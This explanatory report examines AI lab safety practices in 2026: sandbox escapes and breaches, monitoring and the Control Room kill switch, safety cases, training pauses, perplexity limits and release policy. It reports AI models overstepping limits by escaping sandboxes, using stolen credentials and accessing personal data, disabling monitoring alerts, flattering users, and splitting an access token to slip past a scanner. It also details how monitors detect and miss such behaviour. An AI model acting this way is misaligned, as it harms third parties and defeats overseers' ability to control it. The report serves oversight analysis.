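While working on an impossible task, one of the models found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed somebody's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had coordinated with each other or deliberately tried to escape human oversight. That seems plausible, since the models didn't have to break out to reach the internet through the open connection.

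Anthropic had announced breaches of this kind in July and September, after searching old transcripts, although Hindustan Times describes the incidents as previously undisclosed. A company can learn from such a search whom to notify and what to fix, but too late to protect the people affected. When a session runs for 34 hours, staff have plenty of time to intervene if somebody is watching.

Anthropic's incidents began with a contractor's mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way past the restrictions. In both cases, the company was safety-testing a model's hacking ability, and an impossible task gave the model a reason to keep looking for another way to succeed. Live monitoring would have been useful both times because it doesn't depend on knowing in advance how a model will get out.

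### Replaying July with better monitors

OpenAI extended its monitoring after July and tested the new system on recordings of the incident in which agents escaped their sandbox and breached Hugging Face. Business Today reports that in this test the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach.

This is a large improvement, since the real alert came six days after the breach had ended. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI had also used the incident to improve its monitoring of the same kinds of behaviour, so the replay shows that the system can catch an attack much like July's but is weaker evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar one.

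It's also unclear which escape OpenAI used as the starting point for the replay's "more than 30 hours". According to its technical report, the agents first reached the internet after the service was rebuilt, about 76 hours before they first extracted information from Hugging Face's production systems. The replay's figure fits better with a later escape, on the night of 9 July. If OpenAI counted from then, the result doesn't show how quickly the system would have caught the earlier access.

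More importantly, the replay tested only the alert. An alert 30 hours before a breach prevents it only if somebody decides to stop the agents and can do so. The staff who investigated the 27 June alarm had two weeks before the breach and still let the run continue.

### The incident of 20 September

In the next real incident, on 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

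OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. According to NDTV, the company said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

| Step | July incident | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| Alert that led to a stop | Eleven days after agents reached the internet on 8 July | Within 15 minutes |
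| Human review | Same day | Three minutes after the alert |
| Stop | Tests stopped from 19–20 July; last known copy of the model shut down on 29 July | By hand, about two and a half hours later |

The detection worked on a live incident rather than a replay. The automatic stop failed, which seems to have made the human decision harder. People who expect a system to stop dangerous activity may take its inaction as a sign that the activity is acceptable.

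Under the August rule, if this alert was one of the most serious kind, staff should have paused the run after 30 minutes unless they could show that it was a false alarm. The breach was real, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI's rule was reasonable, but its staff either didn't think it applied or didn't follow it in time.

The harm seems to have been small, since the model got only limited access and used it to contact a chatbot. Two and a half hours could matter much more with a model like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI afterwards paused tool-using work with its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

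### Control Room

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs, called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training run or a test, Control Room gives it an identification number. Every time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If somebody has ordered the job to stop, the engine produces no more output for it.

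The job's own program therefore doesn't have to respond to an instruction to stop. OpenAI's researchers write many such programs and change them often, so a shutdown feature in each one would be easy to leave out or break. Far fewer programs run the models, and OpenAI can maintain the check in those. The company also requires every research job that uses agents to have an approved safety case, so Control Room gives it a central list of what is running and why. Such a list would have helped in July, when staff needed more than a week to find the last copy.

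OpenAI says that output stops within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the order. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay, which exists because the engines store permissions for a short time instead of requesting a new one for every piece of output. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again. The Insider reports that this applied at first only to research on frontier models, with other research to follow within days. Refusing requests during a failure is safer, but it means that a fault in one service can halt much of the company's research.

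The effect on the total response time depends mostly on the other steps:

total time = time to alert + time to decide + time to stop

If an alert takes 15 minutes, as in September, and staff use the full 30 minutes that the August rule allows, Control Room would end the run within about 46 minutes. If a monitor triggers the stop itself, which Control Room allows, the total falls to just under 16 minutes. Eliminating the 35 seconds would hardly change either total. OpenAI would save much more time by speeding up alerts or by letting monitors stop more runs without waiting for a person.

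But automatic stops interrupt harmless work when the monitor raises a false alarm, and researchers may press for a less sensitive system if that happens often. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room to stop a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms. OpenAI has also not published independent measurements of the system under different conditions, so the 35-second figure is the company's own.

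Control Room doesn't stop a model from attempting something dangerous, and it can't undo what the model has already done. CIOL points out that a job's program may keep running after losing access to the model. A program that an agent had started on someone else's computer could presumably keep running too. If someone stole the weights and ran them on other machines, OpenAI's permission checks would no longer apply.

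### What monitors can miss

In July, OpenAI's best monitors were running on other work. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for any tool use by Astra. This closes the July gap in coverage, but the company must still judge correctly which models are capable enough to need monitoring. Monitoring everything would be safer but would take even more computing power.

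Agents can also interfere with the monitoring. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened or turned off monitoring alerts during two internal coding tasks. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

Much of the monitoring depends on readable reasoning, as OpenAI acknowledges, and this may be the limit that matters most as models improve. The July agents wrote about their plans very openly, which is one reason the replay worked so well. Those agents ran on IM1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's sandbagging tests showed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be much harder to read.

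The replay is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the same system would catch Astra if it hid its intentions. OpenAI seems to recognise the problem, since the description of the Astra overview on its *Safety Systems* page mentions the remaining challenges of monitoring model reasoning.

Developers can rely partly on evidence other than a model's reasoning, such as its internal activity, its use of tools, and network and account records. Ordinary security tools raised the alarms on 27 June and 19 July without using the model's reasoning. But actions are often ambiguous by themselves, especially in a hacking test, where the agent may be supposed to attack a computer. In OpenAI's 2025 coding experiment, the monitor caught far less of the cheating when it could see only the model's actions.

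## Deciding when a model may move to the next stage

A developer that can stop a model within 35 seconds still has to decide whether to stop it. It also has to decide whether to start a large training run, whether to continue it, whether staff may use the model, and whether the public may. Each approval gives the model more time to act, access to more systems, or more users, so each should require stronger evidence than the last.

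### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's November account of its process has three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Starting and continuing a run both belong to the research stage. The table combines that account with practices the company described between August and December 2026.

| Decision | Main evidence | Main protection if the evidence is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large run | Behaviour of models in smaller runs; attempts to break out of the sandbox; an approved safety case if the model will act as an agent | Containment and monitoring |
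| Continue the run | How often monitors flag the model as training goes on; tests of whether monitors can still read its intentions | Containment, monitoring and a central stop |
| Allow internal use | Alignment evaluations; results from limited use | Monitoring of every deployment that uses tools; access limits |
| Release to the public | Tests of capabilities and safeguards; experience from internal use | Filters, account rules and monitoring |

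Authority over releases is clear. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises and senior management decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The November account is less definite about the earlier decisions, which "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. Some flexibility makes sense because a board committee can't look at every small experiment, but this wording lets OpenAI choose which training runs its most senior safety bodies see.

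Those bodies also depend on what staff tell them. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to both bodies. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that staff need clear procedures and the freedom to raise concerns without fear. The three have an obvious interest in the dispute, but whoever is right about the dismissals, a committee can't provide much oversight if it hears only good news.

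### Rules for internal use

Once employees start using a model for practical work, OpenAI relies less on the sandbox and more on the model's alignment, limits built into the surrounding system, and live monitoring. According to IT之家, the main concerns at this stage are that a model might get around security restrictions, leak data, or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

Before restoring access to the model it had withdrawn from internal use in 2026, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The company then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported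 no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

The sequence is sensible, but two details weaken it. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the model may continue, and the user is usually the person who most wants the task finished. OpenAI also rated as low-severity a case in which the model tried, for no good reason, to access other employees' computing jobs. The attempt failed and did no damage, but such behaviour would worry an investigator after a real breach.

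### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The model was about to launch, competitors were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing a large investment round. He delayed the launch for more tests, a decision he called "painful". After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

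Anthropic's shift towards overall judgements of risk lets it respond to dangers that no threshold describes, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when it has broken its own rules. Anthropic can also change those rules. In 2025, it told Obsolete for the article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. The board first consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable.

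Google DeepMind ties its reviews more closely to capability. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety-case review before an external launch if the model has reached a relevant Critical Capability Level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also calls for a review before large internal deployments. OpenAI's newer process requires a review at each stage, so it should be less likely to miss a model that misbehaves without crossing a capability threshold. All three companies make the final decision themselves.

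### How a safety case works

The safety case comes from older industries, and Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The people writing the case divide this claim into sub-claims that are easier to check, and attach evidence to each one. They must also explain why the evidence supports the sub-claim and state their assumptions. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI framework for skipping the explanation. The framework lists test results directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, so a reader can't tell why those results should be enough to establish the claim.

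Apollo Research is assessing four sub-claims at OpenAI, which TheZvi lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, strong tests do not bring out subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim supports the second and third, because a search that found no subversion would be much less reassuring if a model could hide its reasoning.

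Suppose a developer uses the method during training to argue that a reinforcement learning run can continue for two weeks without an unacceptable risk of serious harm outside the company. The case covers a fixed set of training environments with no live internet access. For serious harm to occur, the model would have to try to escape, succeed, and do damage before anyone stopped it. Each sub-claim addresses one of these steps.

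| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training is not making the model more likely to try to get out | Reviewers have checked the environments, and monitors are not flagging the model more often | A steady number of flags means that misbehaviour is steady, and that the model isn't just hiding it better |
| The model cannot get out | Strong models, including a recent checkpoint of this one, have tried and failed | The model will not become much better at this within two weeks |
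| If it does get out, staff will stop it in time | Monitors caught staged escapes, and staff stopped them within an hour | The model's reasoning stays as readable as it was in the staged escapes |

The weakest assumption is that the model's reasoning will stay readable. The second sub-claim also depends on a risky assumption, but staff can retest it every few days by having a newer checkpoint attack the sandbox, and they may spot a real escape in network records. A loss of readable reasoning is harder to notice, and it would undermine the first and third sub-claims.

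Suppose the model has a 2% chance of escaping during the two weeks, and monitors miss 5% of escapes. The chance of an undetected escape is then 0.1%. If the model's reasoning becomes unreadable, monitors might miss 40% of escapes. The reassuring trend in flags would also mean little, so the true chance of an escape might be 10%. The chance of an undetected escape would then be 4%, forty times as high. The miss rates come from OpenAI's 2025 experiment on cheating in coding tasks, and the escape rates are invented.

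The developer could strengthen this case by regularly planting known misbehaviour and checking whether the monitors still catch it. It could also approve three days at a time instead of fourteen, or say in advance which results would end the approval early. Writing down the assumptions shows where these precautions are most needed.

### Safety over the whole life of a system

In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases start much later. The developer trains a model, tests it, finds no serious problem, and argues that it is safe to release. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions made throughout its design. Engineers also test it, for example by simulating bird strikes, but the tests are only one part of the safety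 case.

The two-week case above has the same weakness, because it takes the model and its training goals as given. OpenAI had trained IM1, the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, to be persistent and to work with other agents. A case covering the model's whole life would have addressed, before training started, whether to encourage those traits at all and what protections they would require. Feakins and colleagues also dislike separate cases for separate stages, because decisions in one stage affect the risks in the next. They warn that a safety case done badly becomes "paper safety", a document that merely justifies what the company already wanted to do.

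OpenAI replies that it is still working towards proper safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It says that each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This is a fair point, because an aircraft engineer usually knows how changing a part will affect its strength, while an AI developer may not know which training tasks will teach a model to cheat. OpenAI's guidelines also apply before training has finished, earlier than most of the cases that Feakins and colleagues criticise.

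But the guidelines still cover only reinforcement learning, and the difficulty of predicting a model's behaviour is also a reason to start the safety argument earlier. In December, OpenAI said it plans to make adversarial auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases. In these audits, AI agents repeatedly change a task to find ways a model might misbehave. The audits have already caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Using this evidence would make the safety cases harder to pass, but the audits still test a model the company has already chosen to build.

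### The pauses of 2026

Labs decided several times in 2026 not to continue. Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* give the details of OpenAI's August pauses. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* covers the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* covers the delay Anthropic announced in November.

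| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face breach; signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger, tested research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Evidence from smaller runs about behaviour and safeguards |
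| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra's possible Critical rating | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Varied; much of it was still paused on 18 August | Moving the work to a secured environment |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | Training and other tool-using work with its most capable models | 11 days | Confidence in added safeguards |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour by GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned public release | Open-ended | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |
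| Anthropic, October filing | Concern about theft of the weights | Pretraining of a new base model | More than a month | Better security |
| Anthropic, 30 November | No incident, according to Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security |

Anthropic's two entries may describe the same delay. Hindustan Times reported the October filing in the past tense, and if the pause had already happened, it would be a separate event. But both delays affected the pretraining of a next-generation model and were meant to improve security. Their lengths are also consistent, since six weeks is "more than a month", and Anthropic could have decided in October to postpone a run it had planned for November. Because the public accounts leave this unclear, it is safer not to count them as two sacrifices.

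The November delay had some practical results. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. It also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the releases are on hold until Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse.

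Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors always punish a public company for caution.

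Most of these decisions set vague conditions for resuming. Anthropic has to be satisfied with its own progress, and OpenAI has to be confident in its own safeguards. OpenAI's rule for Astra was more concrete, because staff could at least check whether a particular job had moved to a secured environment. If companies published concrete conditions when they paused, outsiders could later judge whether the companies had met them.

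### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic has also introduced an experimental waiting period. When it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. Amodei says that current models can't build their successors without people, but could soon be able to. Earlier in November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, largely with help from AI.

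Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control. The waiting period probably has little direct effect on the speed of research. If a new model made research 20% faster than the old one did, 14 days of work with the old model would take just under 12 days with the new one, so the rule would delay researchers by a little over two days.

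The greater benefit is time to study the model before its faults pass to other models. Two weeks is enough to find some problems, particularly if staff use the model for safety work during that time, but some faults appear only in practical use, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. The exemption for safety work could also become a loophole, because work that makes a model easier to monitor or control may also make it more useful.

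Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an expert agency could extend. If a company produced a new frontier model every 90 days, a 90-day rule would always keep its capabilities research at least one model behind, while a 14-day rule would do so about a sixth of the time. The difference between Anthropic's recommendation and its practice shows how much competition matters, though Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its own waiting period.

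### Limits based on perplexity

A waiting period slows the use of a finished model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed capability limits on the models developers may build. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he suggests basing these limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A model gives a probability to every possible next token. To measure perplexity, testers take text that the model did not see in training and record the probability pᵢ that it gave to each token that really came next. Over N tokens,

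log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e raised to this number. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The perplexities below assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI links to this level |
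|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor models better. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he eventually wants a series of limits, each with its own conditions. He thinks AI could help produce a surge of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, too fast for safety work to keep up.

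Perplexity is attractive mainly because developers can measure it during pretraining, before the model has tools or users. A limit could therefore apply before anyone knows exactly which new abilities to test for. Pachocki admits that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. Perplexity is therefore a poor predictor of any particular danger, but this uncertainty also supports his case for stopping at an agreed point to examine the model.

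The strongest objection is that perplexity misses much of what makes current models capable. TheZvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the progress in that time came from reinforcement learning and reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all of it. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and proposes using other measurements as well, but the decision would then depend heavily on them.

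Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal codebase, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), and a model may predict one company's code better than another's. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average error per token. Microsoft could directly compare its MAI-2 Base model, which scored 0.819, only because it used the same tokens and had OpenAI's permission to use its test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring prediction error per byte of text. This would remove the differences caused by tokens, but companies would still need to share test data.

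Sam Altman and Microsoft have supported the proposal, and TheZvi wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date. For now, the proposal gives outsiders a useful new measure of progress but doesn't require any company to stop.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

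Anthropic once had a firmer commitment. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) describes its pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. The policy also committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Amodei hoped that competitors would make similar promises and that laws would follow. UK government guidance also advised developers to set thresholds in advance and be ready to pause.

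In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause and made an exception for cases where a competitor had already released a comparable model. It reasoned that if it alone paused, the danger would remain and less careful companies would be in the lead.

Anthropic's history partly supports this. In 2022, Amodei held back the first version of Claude for more safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. In his November essay, Amodei called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

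Critics can point out that, by Amodei's own account, leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a comparable model will usually exist soon after Anthropic builds a dangerous one, and often before. The exception could therefore apply in most of the cases the pledge was written for. Anthropic itself would also judge whether the other model was comparable.

An earlier promise had also changed. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would define its fourth safety level before reaching the third. In May 2025, Obsolete reported that Anthropic had released a model under the third level's protections without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that a later version of the policy had replaced the original commitment, and that it follows a defined process for such changes. But a company can follow its process and still weaken a promise that has become hard to keep,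 and Obsolete noted that the only penalty is damage to the company's reputation.

The delays of 2026 show that Anthropic can still be cautious without the pledge. But unlike a promise, a voluntary policy lets the company delay only when it can afford to. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, as quoted by TheZvi, the company's call to slow frontier development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers write such sentences to protect a company from lawsuits, but this one also gives outsiders reason not to treat the call as a commitment.

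Amodei now wants the law to block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds unless safety and security improve too. This resembles the old pledge, except that it would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which addresses the company's main objection to stopping alone. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that it would give officials too much power and let the largest labs write rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. Both are real risks, though currently the labs' own executives have the power to decide.

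## Testing before release versus continuous monitoring

In 2026, labs made most of their pauses before release. Once the public is using a model, its developer has to rely on other tools, and the dispute over where to concentrate safety effort is partly about how well those tools work. If a company can quickly find and undo its mistakes after release, its testing doesn't have to catch all of them. Otherwise, it needs either very good tests or checks that start much earlier.

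### What a developer can do after release

People can reach a closed model only through the servers of its developer or the developer's partners, so the company can record how they use it. The simplest data are ratings, complaints and how often people come back. Automated filters search conversations for signs of abuse, such as repeated requests for help with an attack, and investigators can then examine the whole account. Users, journalists and researchers also report failures that the filters weren't designed to detect. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also mentions open-source intelligence, which means searching public material for signs of misuse.

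The company can respond in several ways. A ban stops one person, who may open another account, and it can't take back the answers that person already has. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, affects everyone within hours but only influences the model's behavior. A rollback, which replaces the model with an earlier version, is the most thorough response if the earlier version was better.

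Ziosi and colleagues point out that monitoring mainly detects problems and doesn't directly reduce risk. It helps only if a warning leads to a review, a restriction or a rollback in time. They add that monitors can become less accurate as models and their users change.

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of the response matters. Suppose a fault causes harm in a fraction r of conversations, and people hold n conversations a day. The company needs to see k cases before it recognises the fault, and then takes D days to remove it. The expected number of harmful cases is

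k + r × n × D

As a hypothetical example, assume that the fault appears in 1 in 100,000 conversations, and that the company needs ten cases and notices every one. With 100 million conversations a day, it finds ten cases within 15 minutes, but another 3,000 occur during a three-day response. If only 1% of users have the new model, finding ten cases takes a whole day, but only 30 more occur during the response.

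A gradual release therefore greatly reduces the harm done while the company reacts, but it doesn't prevent the first k cases. Even one case may be too many if it involves biological weapons, although ten cases of flattery are tolerable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

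OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, although none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users who got the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. But some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the measurements more weight than these impressions and released the new version.

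OpenAI had a warning from its own staff before the launch, but accounts differ on how clear it was. OpenAI says that some testers were more worried about tone and style, and that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which draws on New York Times reporting, says that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had called the model too sycophantic, and that management approved the release to prioritise engagement. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, so its version is hard to dismiss.

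OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Users found that the updated model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI saw from early usage and feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The response was fairly quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a very large number of people could have used the faulty model.

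Users tried the model in an A/B test before the full release, and their reactions made OpenAI more confident in it. But flattery can raise ratings, and real use reveals a problem only if the company measures something that the problem makes worse.

Most of the changes OpenAI promised afterwards affected its pre-release checks. It said it would add sycophancy tests and block launches over problems in areas such as deception and personality, even when the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It planned an optional "alpha" phase for users willing to give early feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, because it had expected this one to be minor and had not announced it in advance.

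The Decoder reports that the version OpenAI restored dated from March and had sycophancy problems of its own, so the rollback only partly fixed the problem. That same month, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). OpenAI therefore caught a sudden change within a weekend but missed the scale of a slower problem that had begun earlier.

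### The case for release as the main gate

The traditional argument for concentrating on release is that release gives far more people access to a model, including some who want to do harm, and that some of the harm can't be undone. The company also has much more control before release than after, so it should do its strictest check then.

Few dispute that a model reaches far more people once it is released. OpenAI has thousands of employees, but the GPT-4o update went out within two days to a service with hundreds of millions of users.

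The claim that release may be irreversible is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2, an open-weight model that it said came close to the best American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the model's system card mentioned no pre-release safety tests. DeepSeek may have run tests without reporting them, but outsiders could not tell.

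None of the tools described above works well on such a model. The developer can't see most conversations or ban most users, and it can't replace copies that other people have saved. Users can also easily undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model. After its release, people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate widely.

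The DeepSeek example shows that a developer who skips the tests has no later chance to correct a mistake, but it doesn't show that skipping them caused harm. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim thought V3.2 itself probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and he knew of few concrete cases of serious harm from DeepSeek's models.

Even a good test before release comes late for an open-weight model, because the only protection that stays with the weights is what training has built into them. Ziosi and colleagues describe early evidence that filtering the training data can leave lasting gaps in a model's knowledge of complex areas such as science. Removing knowledge after training is more fragile, since a determined user can often restore it. OpenAI says that developers deciding whether to share weights should consider how a malicious person could modify the model, including by training it further.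 A developer who wants to publish weights safely therefore has to start work during pretraining.

Releasing a closed model is only partly reversible, because the company can switch the model off but can't take back what others have learned from it. After OpenAI closed the submission that its long-running model had published without permission, six later record-setting entries in the same competition still cited that submission, including one by a Claude model. This was harmless, and perhaps useful, but a working cyberattack could spread the same way.

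One objection is that no test can make a general-purpose tool safe. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay against early proposals to regulate AI development, compares models to computers and pens, which nobody can guarantee will be harmless. The essay favours rules on how people use models, and warns that controls on development could concentrate power in a few hands. Tests can't guarantee safety, but they can still be worthwhile if they make harm less likely. Rules on use also work only if somebody can enforce them. When a model's weights are open, the police can often act only after the harm is done, which would do little to protect people from a pandemic.

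A more practical weakness is that release tests are done under pressure to launch. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they had far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). By this stage, the company has already paid for the model, and its competitors may be about to launch theirs, so a bad result is especially damaging just when the company most needs to take it seriously. Delay would have been easy with GPT-4o, because OpenAI could have kept the existing version and lost little, but it launched the new one anyway.

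### When holding a model back can backfire

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, raises a different problem with this approach. A company that delays release may keep using the model internally, including to build the next one. Its author is mainly worried about a takeover by a misaligned AI, or by a small group that controls an AI. If a misaligned model does most of the work of building its successors, it may pass on its goals long before any of them reaches a release test. By then, the author argues, the most capable model may know how to pass the test or influence the people deciding whether to release it.

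Meanwhile, outsiders don't know what the best models can do. Researchers can't study them, governments have less reason to react, and the company's advantage over everyone else grows. The author therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. One example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic's staff had been using since 24 February and which was still not public four months later.

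The author concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, especially for the first models that could help cause a catastrophe. Public release also lets other companies use the model for their own AI research, which the author considers possibly its biggest disadvantage. The argument for release depends heavily on a takeover scenario that nobody can test directly, so it is a weak reason to release a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon.

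It is much easier to accept the narrower claim that delaying a release protects people from outside misuse but does nothing about what the model may do inside the company. Anthropic's November 2026 delay came closer to what the essay recommends because it also covered pretraining and internal use.

### The case for learning from use

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of gradually more capable models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it then expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump. It now expects steady progress. If that is right, the current model is the best available guide to the next one, and releasing it also gives society time to adapt.

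This argument holds only if progress is gradual enough for lessons to carry over, real use reveals failures that tests miss, and the company can correct those failures before they do serious damage.

Continuous monitoring has better support than testing before release, because OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in ways that tests had missed. In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran. OpenAI says that improving the model's performance on tests based on such failures also made it safer in use.

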